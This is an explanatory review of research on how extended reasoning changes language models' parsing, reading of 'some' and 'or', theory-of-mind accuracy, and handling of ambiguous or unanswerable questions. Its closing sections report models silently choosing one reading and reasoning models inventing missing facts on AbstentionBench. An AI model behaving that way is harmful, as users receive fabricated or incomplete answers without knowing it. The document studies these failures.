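Easy questions asked what someone did or who did something to them. Medium questions asked how many entities there were or, for example, what "the entity that was startled" did. Hard questions asked what events led up to an action or what its consequences were. The table shows accuracy at level 6, first without thinking and then with it.

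| Model | Questions | Plausible | Gain | Implausible | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Easy | 80.9 → 94.6 | +13.7 | 43.0 → 91.9 | +48.9 |
| | Medium | 55.7 → 84.1 | +28.4 | 57.4 → 71.0 | +13.6 |
| | Hard | 18.0 → 58.8 | +40.8 | 15.6 → 60.8 | +45.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Easy | 54.6 → 79.1 | +24.5 | 32.7 → 69.0 | +36.3 |
| | Medium | 46.7 → 75.8 | +29.1 | 34.1 → 56.0 | +21.9 |
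| | Hard | 7.2 → 32.7 | +25.5 | 6.2 → 23.6 | +17.4 |
| DeepSeek (V3, then R1) | Easy | 45.6 → 89.5 | +43.9 | 20.1 → 68.8 | +48.7 |
| | Medium | 55.6 → 65.3 | +9.7 | 56.0 → 56.7 | +0.7 |
| | Hard | 18.8 → 51.4 | +32.6 | 16.8 → 34.3 | +17.5 |

Thinking helped in every row, usually by a lot. The DeepSeek rows compare two models with different weights, but each of the other rows compares a single model with thinking off and on. The instructions allowed only a short answer with no explanation, so the models had no room to work through the sentence when thinking was off. The researchers ran each question once with thinking and averaged ten runs without it, but gains this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

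Madhusudan and colleagues report that Claude gained more from thinking on implausible sentences while Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible ones, but this difference appears only on hard questions. All three gained more on implausible sentences when the questions were easy, and more on plausible ones when the questions were of medium difficulty. The difference on hard questions suggests that thinking made Claude rely more on grammar there and left the other two relying on world knowledge.

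The easy questions are probably the best measure of parsing, because the hard ones are difficult for other reasons too. On plausible level 1 sentences, Claude without thinking got 99.2% of the easy questions right but only 44.5% of the hard ones. One hard question asks for "the consequence of the dog's involvement", and the expected answer is "none". On the easy questions at level 6, thinking cut Claude's accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences from 37.9 points to 2.7. Gemini's gap shrank from 21.9 to 10.1, and DeepSeek's only from 25.5 to 20.7.

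### When written steps recover the reading

The traces show how a model can use the extra text. In one level 4 sentence, a photographer seats a police officer, who photographs a teacher, who reads rights to a mailman. Asked who read rights to the mailman, Claude worked outward from the innermost clause and correctly answered the teacher. Gemini's trace had the police officer reading the rights, as world knowledge would suggest, then concluded that nobody had read rights to the mailman, and Gemini left the question unanswered. DeepSeek-R1 also answered correctly, but in its 3,498 tokens of reasoning it had decided that the sentence didn't contain the answer, so its response looks more like a lucky guess than a correct reading of the sentence.

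Written steps suit center-embedded sentences because the sentence contains all the information needed, and the difficulty is keeping track of it. Steps can also help with word senses. Zhou and colleagues had Mistral-7B choose a sense for each of the two sentences separately, then compared the choices automatically. This raised its accuracy on the same-meaning task from 61.5% to 82.3%, so the model could evidently do each step but not combine them. The same procedure slightly lowered the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, from 95.2% to 93.5%.

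Thinking can make a model less accurate when it already answers well without it. On medium questions about implausible level 1 sentences, which have only one embedded clause, thinking lowered Claude's accuracy from 95.0% to 82.5% and Gemini's from 100% to 80.0%.

More thinking also can't settle what the question leaves open. One sentence mentions a lawyer, a judge, a mayor and the lawyer's case, and the question asks how many entities there are. The answer key gives three, although the paper's main text treats four as correct. DeepSeek-R1 used 2,658 tokens considering whether a case counts and answered four, but it could not have worked out the test's intended meaning of "entity" by parsing the sentence. Implicatures also depend on more than the words, and Kou and colleagues found that thinking shifted 30 of 40 open reasoning models toward reading them literally.

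## Why can thinking make a model take "some" and "or" literally?

A listener who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do. The sentence would still be true if every boy played, but the listener assumes that a speaker who knew that would have said "all". Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature, because "some" and "all" lie on a scale from weaker to stronger, and choosing the weaker word suggests that the stronger one doesn't apply. "Or" works the same way. "You can have soup or salad" suggests that you can't have both, since a waiter offering both would have said "and".

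### Two accounts of human listeners

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued in 1986 that listeners work out every implicature by inference, and that this takes mental effort. Lewis Bott and Ira Noveck's 2004 experiment supports this view. Adults judged sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals", which is literally true but misleading because all elephants are. Those who rejected these sentences took longer to answer than those who accepted them, and fewer people rejected them when they had to answer quickly. Reading "some" as "some but not all" therefore seems to take time, although later studies found that listeners can do it immediately when the alternative "all" is easy to bring to mind.

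Stephen Levinson's account, published in 2000, starts from the opposite assumption, that "some" implies "not all" by default and the listener cancels that inference if there is evidence against it. "Some boys play, in fact all of them do" is not a contradiction, because the second half cancels what the first half suggested.

Kou and colleagues used both accounts to predict what happens when a model thinks for longer. If implicatures take effort and thinking supplies it, more thinking should produce more pragmatic readings of every kind. If implicatures are defaults, thinking could remove them, but only if we also assume that models use it to check what the words strictly entail. That assumption is plausible for Qwen3, which was trained to think largely on examples from mathematics, code, logic and science. On the default account, thinking should preserve or improve a model's grasp of implicatures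 that depend on the situation, because no particular word triggers them by default. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the reply is "I wore gloves", the listener has to infer that the answer is "no".

A third possibility is that pragmatic reading grows with competence. Children accept sentences like the one about elephants far more often than adults do. If models are similar, thinking would make weak models more literal and strong ones more pragmatic.

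### Measuring which reading a model takes

A typical test item reads: 'A speaker says: "Some teenagers criticize Guy." Second statement: "Not all teenagers criticize Guy."' The question that follows is whether the model would conclude that the speaker believes the second statement. "Yes" is the pragmatic reading and "no" the literal one. The items for "some" and "or" came from IMPPRES, an existing collection of sentence pairs built from templates. Other items tested indirect answers, metaphors, presuppositions (things a speaker takes for granted) and adjectives such as "adequate", which suggests "not good".

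Kou and colleagues gave each model every item three times in each condition, with the answer options in random order. Their main measure, R, is the share of valid answers that take the pragmatic reading, averaged over items. If a model takes the pragmatic reading in two of its three answers to an item, that item contributes 0.67. The effect of thinking is the difference

ΔR = R(thinking) − R(no thinking)

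in percentage points, so a negative number means that thinking made the model more literal. "Thinking" here means that the model stops when it chooses to, up to a safety limit of 8,192 tokens.

A second measure uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers, given the question *x* and the trace *y*:

L = log [ p(pragmatic answer | x, y) / p(literal answer | x, y) ]

L is zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when the model favors the pragmatic one. For example, if the pragmatic answer has a probability of 0.6 and the other has 0.3, L is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. L can detect a change too small to alter the chosen answer, and it doesn't require software to read the model's reply.

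### What happened to "some" and "or"

The table shows ΔR for seven models. The last two columns come from a version of the test in which the model chose whether the second sentence must be true, may be true or false, or must be false.

| Model | Comparison | "Some", yes/no | "Or", yes/no | "Some", three-way | "Or", three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off to on | −28.2 | −36.4 | −34.0 | −13.8 |
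| Qwen3-32B | Off to on | −51.3 | −46.5 | −38.0 | −19.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Low to high effort | −30.8 | −24.7 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 | Minimal to high effort | −20.6 | −18.8 | −6.2 | −11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off to a 16,000-token budget | +21.2 | +10.6* | −5.1 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Off to on | +8.9 | +1.9* | Not run | Not run |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off to on | +16.9 | +4.4* | Not run | Not run |

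\* The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

With thinking, 30 of the 40 open models became significantly more literal on "some", "or" or both, and also passed checks on the answer format. Four became less literal, one became more literal only in the yes/no format, and five showed no significant change. Chance alone would make only about two of the 40 significantly more literal, even when a shift on either word counts. But the models are not 40 independent tests, because many belong to the Qwen family or derive from it.

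The main test had only 26 to 33 items per word, so the estimates for single models are rough. For Qwen3-8B on "some", the 95% interval runs from −41.0 to −16.7. A larger set of 300 items per word gave a shift of −37.7 points on both words. Across the models tested on it, 47 of 48 shifts stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. Machine-translated German and Chinese items also showed a fall, although a check of 20 Chinese items found errors in three.

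On the larger set, Qwen3-8B already took "some" literally most of the time without thinking. It chose the pragmatic reading 38.8% of the time without thinking and 1.1% with it, so calling that reading its "default" isn't quite accurate. The term fits Qwen3-32B better, since it chose the pragmatic reading of "some" about 65% of the time without thinking.

### Literal readings or just more "no" answers?

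A model would also look more literal on these questions if thinking just made it say "no" more often. To test for this, Kou and colleagues reworded the question to ask whether the speaker's sentence leaves open the possibility that the second statement is true, which makes "yes" the literal answer instead of the pragmatic one.

With this wording, thinking made Qwen3-8B more pragmatic, by 22.7 points from a starting point near zero. Thinking therefore made the model answer "no" more often under both wordings, and part of its −28.2-point change must come from that tendency. Two other models give clearer evidence. Thinking made Qwen3.5-9B more literal under both wordings (−31.7 points on the reworded question), and more effort did the same for gpt-oss-20b on "some" (−11.7). A growing tendency to answer "no" can't explain GPT-5's shift either, because higher effort made it say "yes" 26.9 points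 more often when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence and left only the question.

The same checks explain some of the exceptions. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" more often even when there was no sentence to interpret, and it became 13 points less pragmatic under the reworded question, so much of its apparent gain is a shift toward "yes". Claude Opus 4.8 moved slightly toward the pragmatic reading under both wordings, which suggests a small real gain. DeepSeek-V4's gain may also be real, but the model took only the yes/no test, so a shift toward "yes" could explain the gain instead.

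### When is the literal reading a mistake?

Kou and colleagues based their main results on questions about what the speaker believes, because a literal answer is correct when the question is whether a sentence is true. But they rely on a three-way test for much of their protection against the model's yes/no habits, and in that test they ask the model to assume that the first sentence is true and decide whether the second follows. Strictly, "not all" doesn't follow from "some", so "it may be true or false" is arguably the best answer. If thinking makes the model more literal on this test, that looks more like better logic than worse interpretation. The researchers acknowledge that this format changes the question from belief to inference.

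With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more pragmatic when asked about the speaker's belief and more literal when asked what follows. A reader who understood both questions might do the same, but Sonnet's shift toward "yes" makes it hard to conclude that the model understood them that well.

Some of the yes/no items also have a doubtful intended reading. In one example from the paper, the speaker says "All teenagers criticize Guy", and the question is whether the speaker believes that "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is false. The pragmatic answer appears to be "yes", because "some" is taken to mean "some but not all". Yet most people would probably say that if all of them do, some of them do. Averages over the items can also mislead, because thinking affects different items differently. In Qwen3.8-27B, thinking lowered the rate of pragmatic readings of "some" by 59.7 points when both sentences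 contained a negation, but raised it by 56.2 points when only the speaker's sentence contained one.

What the speaker knows also affects whether it is fair to infer "not all" from "some". A teacher who has marked every exam and says that some students passed implies that the rest failed, but a teacher who has marked only half of them does not. The scenarios that Kou and colleagues wrote themselves specify whether the speaker has checked every case. This determines which reading is right, so these scenarios are the best items for telling a misreading from a legitimate literal answer.

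At low effort, gpt-oss-120b distinguished the two situations well, with an 84.0-point gap in how often it took the pragmatic reading. High effort reduced the gap to 62.5 points, so the model interpreted the speaker less well, but this result comes from one model. Most of the others made little use of the speaker's knowledge to begin with, and Qwen3-32B's gap with thinking on was only 4.2 points.

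### A test with real conversations

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 46 uses of "some" in transcribed telephone conversations. In one, the speaker complains that some places "really nail them for tax", and the model must say whether the interpretation "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax" is true or false. Human participants instead rated how likely each interpretation was, and they leaned toward "some, but not all" in all 46 cases. The table shows how often models judged this interpretation true.

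| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.8% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.1% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.7% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.4% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1% | 82.6% |

Six of the eight models accepted fewer implicatures with thinking, though for Qwen3-32B the difference is a single item. Qwen3-0.6B accepted more, but without thinking it failed every item of every type in the test, so it was evidently not interpreting anything. The researchers had limited Qwen3's thinking to 512 tokens, which hid most of the drop for Qwen3-8B. When Kou and colleagues repeated the test on that model, acceptance fell from 100% without thinking to 89.9% with the 512-token limit and 65.2% with no limit.

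The high scores without thinking may not be evidence of much understanding, though. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also asked models to judge each interpretation without seeing what the speaker had said, and Qwen3-8B still called 97.8% of them true. The claim that some but not all places tax heavily, for example, is plausible even without the speaker's words. Thinking may have made the model stop relying on this plausibility without helping it understand the speaker better. The true/false format is another problem, because a model that considers the implicature only possible can't say so and may choose "false".

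In the same study, thinking also made the models better at revising an inference when the speaker casts doubt on it. If the speaker adds "I think they all do that now", the listener should become less confident in "not all". With thinking, Qwen3-14B lowered its estimate on 97.8% of items, up from 67.4%, and Qwen3-4B did so on 82.6%, up from 30.4%. Close attention to what the words entail should help with this, which fits the idea that thinking favors checking over guessing.

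### A little thinking does the opposite

Both accounts of human listeners predict a steady trend, but the effect of thinking on how Qwen3-8B read "some" changed direction as the thinking budget grew. The figures are percentage-point changes from no thinking.

| Thinking allowed | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
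| Until the model stops | −28.2 | −36.4 |

In these runs, the software ended the thinking with Qwen3's standard sentence about the user's limited time. That sentence can't explain the shift toward literal readings, because a version without it gave −24.4 on "some" at 1,024 tokens. The paper reports no such comparison at 128 tokens, so the sentence might have exaggerated the early rise.

To find out where in a trace the reading changes, Kou and colleagues kept only the first *t* tokens of a complete trace, inserted the marker that ends thinking, and made the model answer. They repeated this with longer portions of the same trace, from 0 to 2,048 tokens, which gave a curve of R against *t*.

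For Qwen3-8B on "some", the curve started at 35.8% with an empty trace, close to the 38.8% with thinking off. It rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens, then fell to 1.1% by the end. The paper's title calls this pattern "entertain, then cancel". The early rise of 16.2 points is less than half the 37.2-point rise in the budget table, but it appeared without the sentence about limited time and on a much larger set of items.

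More models showed a fall in the pragmatic reading than an early rise. Qwen3-32B had no early rise, and its rate of pragmatic readings of "some" was 17.2 points lower after 128 tokens and 56.7 points lower at the end. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning fell from 61.5% to 9.0%, also without rising first. In Skywork-OR1, the rate dropped within 32 tokens and then stayed flat. Qwen3.5-9B showed both the rise and the fall, but its curve is less reliable because only 637 of its 1,800 traces on "some" gave a valid answer at every cut.

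One printed trace shows how the argument can go. The question is whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. The trace says that "some" means at least one, so the sentence is technically correct. It then considers that the sentence may not be the most precise description, decides that the question asks only for a good one, and settles on "yes". The model had noticed what was odd about the sentence and let its literal truth outweigh it. (Whether a trace like this reports the real cause of the answer is a separate problem.)

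### What cutting a trace can and can't show

A forced answer shows what the model would say if its thinking ended at that point. As Kou and colleagues note, it doesn't reveal an interpretation the model held. In the elephant trace, for example, the thinking was cut off just after "maybe the answer is No", but the model answered "yes".

Cutting the trace short can also distort the answer. In two Qwen3.5 models, the rate of pragmatic readings for adjectives such as "adequate" seemed to jump to between 41% and 45% after 32 to 64 tokens. But L barely changed and still favored the literal answer, so the jump was probably a side effect of answering from an unfinished trace. The early rise on "some" would be more convincing if the paper had reported that L rose too.

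The paper also counts individual traces. In 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces on "some", at least one early cut gave a pragmatic answer and the final answer was literal. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each trace had up to eight cuts. If a model gave the pragmatic answer at random 30% of the time, independently at each cut, 94% of traces with eight cuts would contain at least one pragmatic answer. Answers at neighboring cuts are surely correlated, which would lower that figure, but the average curve is still the better guide to timing.

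Kou and colleagues predicted that words such as "technically" would mark the point where a reasoning trace switches to a literal reading. But these words preceded the switch in only 20.6% of the traces that switched, and they appeared in 39.1% of those that didn't. The switch evidently doesn't depend on a particular phrase.

How the trace starts affects the model's reading. The researchers began some traces with a fixed sentence about what the speaker intends to convey. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's pragmatic reading of "some" from 1.3% to 44.9%, slightly above the 39.7% it had without thinking. A sentence of the same length about careful reasoning raised it only to 11.5%. In Qwen3-8B, the sentence about intent helped much less, reaching 12.8%, and a sentence about strict entailment did almost as well at 9.0%. Still, the Qwen3.5 result suggests that a literal answer depends partly on what the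 trace is about and isn't an unavoidable result of writing more text.

### Which training makes a model literal?

The researchers had expected the literal readings to come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practices on problems whose answers a program can check. They scored the same model families at successive stages of training, without letting the models think before answering, to see when the pragmatic reading of "some" declined.

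In OLMo-3, a family of open models, the rate of pragmatic readings fell from 75.6% in the base model to 39.7% after training on examples of written reasoning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, the expected cause, had almost no effect when applied directly to the base model, leaving the rate at 78.2%. In Tülu-3, another open model, the rate fell from 46.2% to 14.1% when the developers trained the model to prefer some responses over others, and the reinforcement learning that followed did not change it. The rate rose in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. It took the pragmatic reading in 85.9% of items, compared with 41.0% for its base model.

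No single kind of training explains all of this. Each stage also uses different data, so a change at one stage doesn't prove that the training method caused it. But the results show that a model can become literal before it does any thinking, which leaves less for thinking to change. In OLMo-3, the further drop from thinking was 32.1 points after preference training but only 2.6 after the last step of reinforcement learning.

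### Answering early

If the pragmatic reading is strongest early in the trace, a system could use the model's answer from that point. Kou and colleagues tried this on questions about what a speaker who uses "some" or "or" believes. Their system identified these questions from the wording of the prompt and took the model's answer after 128 tokens of its own trace. It did not intervene on any other questions.

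Accuracy on the held-out "some" and "or" items rose from 1.2% to 20.5% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 2.2% to 8.1% for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Telling the models what kind of task they faced barely helped with these items (accuracy was 3.5% and 2.6%, respectively), although it raised the overall score more, by 2.3 points against 1.4. Accuracy on literal questions stayed the same only because the system never changed how the model answered them.

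The better of the two models still gave literal answers about 80% of the time. The published comparison also doesn't include turning thinking off for these questions. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B took the pragmatic reading of "some" in 38.8% of the larger set, so turning it off might work better, though the items aren't the same, and would certainly use less compute. The researchers chose the method's settings after two earlier rounds and call it exploratory. The two models also share a base model.

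Four remedies planned in advance failed: a sentence at the start of thinking, a check before it ends, and two kinds of further training on the model's own correct traces. Several predictions about the effect itself also failed. Larger models didn't become more pragmatic with thinking, although the developmental account would suggest they should, and long unrelated text before the question had no consistent effect. The planned overall measure, which combined "some" and "or" with modal verbs, hardly changed in Qwen3-14B (+0.5 points), even though the model became more literal on both "some" and "or". The effect therefore seems specific to those two words.

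### Metaphors and indirect answers

Thinking improved other kinds of inference in the same models. The table shows the change in Qwen3-8B's accuracy.

| What the model must work out | Test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a metaphor | Fig-QA | +10.7 |
| Whether an indirect answer means yes or no | Circa | +17.5 |
| Whether an indirect answer means yes or no | LUDWIG | +6.5* |
| Several kinds of implied meaning | PUB | +10.1 |
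| What a constructed sentence takes for granted | IMPPRES | +22.2 |
| What a naturally occurring sentence takes for granted | NOPE | +9.9 |

\* The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

In one Circa item, someone who is thinking of changing jobs is asked "Do you want a new challenge?" and replies that work has been boring. The model must recognize this as a yes. Kou and colleagues tested 14 models on Circa and NOPE, and thinking made none of them significantly worse on either dataset. The gains on metaphors held for every Qwen3 model from 4B to 32B.

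This contrast is the best argument against the idea that thinking makes models literal in general. The reply about boring work contains neither "yes" nor "no", so a model that checks only the strict meaning finds no answer and has to consider why the person said it. With "some", the model can get an answer from the strict meaning alone and stop there. Extra thinking helps with the indirect reply but hurts with "some", which is hard to explain with the effort account. Levinson's account fits better, if models do use their thinking to check entailment.

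The improvement may not extend to ordinary conversation. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues included 50 context-dependent implicatures from real telephone calls. In one, a speaker mentions living close to a golf course, implying that they play near home. Thinking didn't help any Qwen3 model from 8B up, or either GPT model. GPT-5.4 scored 44% with or without thinking, and GPT-5.2 fell from 50% to 46% with thinking, while humans scored 78%. The researchers asked the models whether each interpretation was true, and that wording may have encouraged caution. Kou and colleagues planned to test whether that wording removes the benefit of thinking, but never ran the comparison.

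### Questions about what people believe

Understanding a speaker often requires theory of mind, which *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* tests directly. Of the models in the paper, only the two Qwen3 models answered both with and without thinking.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, off to on | Qwen3-32B, off to on |
|---|---|---|
| HiToM: beliefs about other people's beliefs | 55.8% → 48.1% | 58.6% → 68.0% |
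| ToMATO: mental states in conversations | 70.5% → 64.8% | 73.2% → 71.4% |
| ToMBench: a broad range of mental states | 67.4% → 72.9% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

Whether more reasoning effort helps or hurts depends on the test and, for HiToM, on the model. In HiToM's stories, characters move objects and sometimes deceive one another. The hardest questions ask where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks the object is. On this test, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. Effort made almost no difference to o3's accuracy on the other two tests.

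The paper attributes the errors to prolonged deliberation, but part of the cause may be its output limit of 2,048 tokens, applied wherever the model allowed. That is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at that length. Many of them could be responses cut off before the model answered. This would also help explain why Qwen3-8B reached 70.6% when the researchers stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

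The effect of thinking also depended on the answer options. HiToM normally lists up to 15 possible locations. Removing this list raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 48.1% to 62.9% with thinking and lowered it from 55.7% to 51.0% without thinking. Thinking therefore reduced accuracy by about 8 points with the list and increased it by about 12 points without it.

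## Does thinking help when a question has several readings or lacks information?

In the tests described so far, each item had one reading marked as correct. Real requests often have several plausible readings or omit something the answer depends on. A model can then answer each reading separately, ask which one the user meant, or abstain (decline to give a definite answer). Choosing one reading without saying so is a bad response, because a user who meant another may never notice.

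The best response depends on the request. Listing the interpretations works well when there are two or three, but it doesn't work for an example in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), where a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give the dog. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned, so the model has to ask for it or explain how to calculate the dose from it. In a long task, though, every question interrupts both the work and the person who has to answer (Pu, Lee and Denton, *LHAW*, 2026).

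### One request, two database queries

Saparina and Lapata's request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" shows what a silent choice can cost. If the budget applies to both genres, the condition in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, is

`(genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20`

If the budget applies only to the thrillers, the condition is

`genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller' AND budget = 20`

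SQL evaluates AND before OR, so without the brackets the budget condition applies only to the thrillers. The two queries return different lists when run on four invented films.

| Film | Genre | Budget | Budget applies to both genres | Budget applies only to thrillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Horror | 20M | Listed | Listed |
| B | Horror | 5M | Not listed | Listed |
| C | Thriller | 20M | Listed | Listed |
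| D | Thriller | 60M | Not listed | Not listed |

A user who wanted every horror film but got the shorter list would not see film B, and could not tell from the list that a film was missing. No single query can return both lists, so the model has to write two queries or ask which list the user wants.

Saparina and Lapata score a model's answers in three ways. Recall is the share of valid answers that the model gives, precision is the share of the model's answers that are valid, and full coverage is the share of questions for which the model gives every valid answer. On the film request, a model that writes only the first query gets 50% recall and 100% precision, and the request doesn't count toward full coverage. A model that writes both queries and a wrong third one gets 100% recall and 67% precision, and the request counts toward full coverage.

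### Instruct and Thinking models

Saparina and Lapata used three datasets. Abg-CoQA contains questions about a passage, like the one about Silesia, and 123 of its test questions are ambiguous. In Ambrosia, with 131 ambiguous test questions, and AmbiQT, with 1,954 examples, the model has to write database queries. They prompted Qwen3 models of two sizes to look for ambiguity and then give each interpretation with its answer. The table shows the Instruct version's score on ambiguous questions, then the Thinking version's.

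| Dataset | Model size | Recall | Precision | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | 4B | 62.3 → 46.2 | 42.7 → 45.3 | 45.5 → 31.7 |
| Abg-CoQA | 235B | 63.1 → 66.2 | 47.0 → 49.7 | 45.5 → 50.4 |
| Ambrosia | 4B | 22.5 → 16.9 | 30.8 → 23.2 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| Ambrosia | 235B | 46.2 → 37.3 | 48.9 → 37.8 | 18.3 → 12.2 |
| AmbiQT | 4B | 20.5 → 20.7 | 27.2 → 25.1 | 9.3 → 12.2 |
| AmbiQT | 235B | 60.5 → 51.8 | 63.2 → 43.2 | 38.2 → 38.1 |

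The Thinking version has no consistent advantage over the Instruct version. At 235B, its lead in full coverage on Abg-CoQA amounts to about six questions and its deficit on Ambrosia to about eight, so either difference could be chance. Its precision on AmbiQT was 20 points lower, which is less likely to be chance because that dataset is much larger. It covered every reading as often as the Instruct version did on AmbiQT, but a larger share of its queries were wrong.

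Some of those losses probably reflect worse SQL rather than worse interpretation. On Ambrosia's unambiguous requests, the Instruct version of the 235B model had a recall of 74.1%, and the Thinking version had 53.7%. A model that often fails to write a correct query for a clear request will also miss valid queries for an ambiguous one, even if it has identified both readings.

The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of thinking itself, because the two versions have different weights and the prompt told both to reason about the user's intent. The Instruct models therefore reasoned too, only more briefly. The prompt mentioned ambiguity, so we can't tell from the results whether either version would have noticed it without being told. In the traces from Abg-CoQA, Saparina and Lapata found that the Thinking models often went over the same interpretation repeatedly without considering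 another, which suggests one way that long reasoning can go wrong.

### Training a model to list the readings

Saparina and Lapata then used reinforcement learning to train the 4B Instruct model to reason about intent. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and the training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward depended on whether the question was ambiguous:

reward for an ambiguous question = valid answers found ÷ all valid answers

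reward for a clear question = valid answers found ÷ all answers given

On the film request, one correct query would earn 0.5 and both would earn 1. A wrong third query would not lower the reward, because the reward here is recall. On a clear request, the right query alone earns 1, but only a third if the model adds two others. A model would therefore lose reward on clear questions if it always listed several readings, and on ambiguous questions if it always gave a single answer. For answers in ordinary language, where an exact match is too strict, the reward gives partial credit for overlapping words. The method needs only a set of valid answers for each question, not written interpretations.

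The table compares full coverage on ambiguous questions for the same 4B model after different treatments. Supervised fine-tuning here means training the model to copy example answers without reasoning first.

| Dataset | Prompt only | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | 45.5% | 20.3% | 61.0% |
| Ambrosia | 3.8% | 58.8% | 74.1% |
| AmbiQT (no training on this dataset) | 9.3% | 9.1% | 49.1% |

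The rise from 3.8% to 74.1% on Ambrosia overstates how much better the model became at finding readings. Its recall on clear requests also rose, from 22.0% to 88.7%, so it had mostly failed to write working queries before. The AmbiQT result is better evidence, because supervised fine-tuning taught the model Ambrosia's queries but gave no benefit on unfamiliar databases.

The trained model still gives extra readings of clear questions. Its precision on clear Abg-CoQA questions was 40.7%, almost the same as before training. Saparina and Lapata argue that an extra reading does less harm than silently choosing a wrong one. That seems right for a user who can skim a list, but less so for a program that has to run one query.

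### Asking the user

Models seldom ask for clarification unless someone tells them to. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could often recognize an ambiguous question when asked whether it was ambiguous, but almost never asked about it when they were simply answering. The Claude models asked most often, in up to about 5% of responses to ambiguous questions without context. (A later section covers neurons that signal ambiguity inside a model.)

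Programming gives a clearer test of whether thinking helps, because a wrong guess produces a program that fails. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a task to compute "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. If A is 2 and B is 3, the first is 25 and the second is 7. The researchers made 419 such tasks by deleting one to three necessary details from complete programming problems. At each turn, the model had to either ask one question or submit its code.

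Extra reasoning made the six models' code more accurate but brought little or no improvement in finding what was missing. This fits the earlier evidence that reasoning helps more with solving a problem than with setting it up. The main measure of the models' questions is somewhat lenient, though:

TKQR = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1) ÷ Σᵢ₌₁^min(n, K) 1 / log₂(i + 1)

*n* is the number of turns the model spends asking questions, *K* is the number of missing details, and *hᵢ* is 1 if question *i* asks about a missing detail that the model hasn't already covered, and 0 otherwise. The logarithms reduce the credit for later questions. But the sum in the denominator stops at *n*, so a model that asks about one of three missing details and then writes its code scores a perfect 1. Fang and colleagues use a separate measure that penalizes stopping too early, so both are needed to judge a model.

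By contrast, one search agent detected more ambiguities when it reasoned more. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) introduces DiscoBench, a set of research questions that become ambiguous partway through, for example because two people fit a description. Raising the reasoning effort of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro from medium to high increased the share of ambiguities it detected from 37.2% to 47.3% and its F1 score for detection by 9.0 points.

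The difference may come from where the ambiguity is. A search agent collects evidence as it goes, and with more effort it can compare candidates and notice that two of them fit. A coding task with a detail deleted still reads naturally, so more thinking brings no new evidence that something is missing. However, the DiscoBench figures come from one model and compare two levels of thinking rather than thinking with no thinking.

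Even strong models did poorly on DiscoBench. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, the researchers tested eleven models released within the previous six months. Without a hint that questions might be ambiguous, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro gave the right final answer to 43.1% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 40.8%, Claude Opus 4.7 to 39.8% and Qwen3.6 Max to 12.3%. Pu and colleagues removed information from long workplace and programming tasks, let models question a simulated user, and also found large differences between frontier models. Neither set of scores compares the same model with and without thinking.

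### Reasoning training and abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets into AbstentionBench, which has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on recent events or call for a personal opinion. Others leave out a detail of the situation or make it unclear what the user wants. The researchers count a response as abstention if it admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty, points out the problem or asks for clarification, so the benchmark doesn't distinguish a clarifying question from a refusal to answer. Their main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

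The researchers tested the effect of reasoning training by comparing two reasoning models with the instruction-following models they derive from: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1-32B with Qwen2.5-32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were also worse at abstaining on mathematics and science questions, the subjects their training emphasized. The researchers had made many of those questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, and the reasoning models often invented the missing facts and solved the resulting problem.

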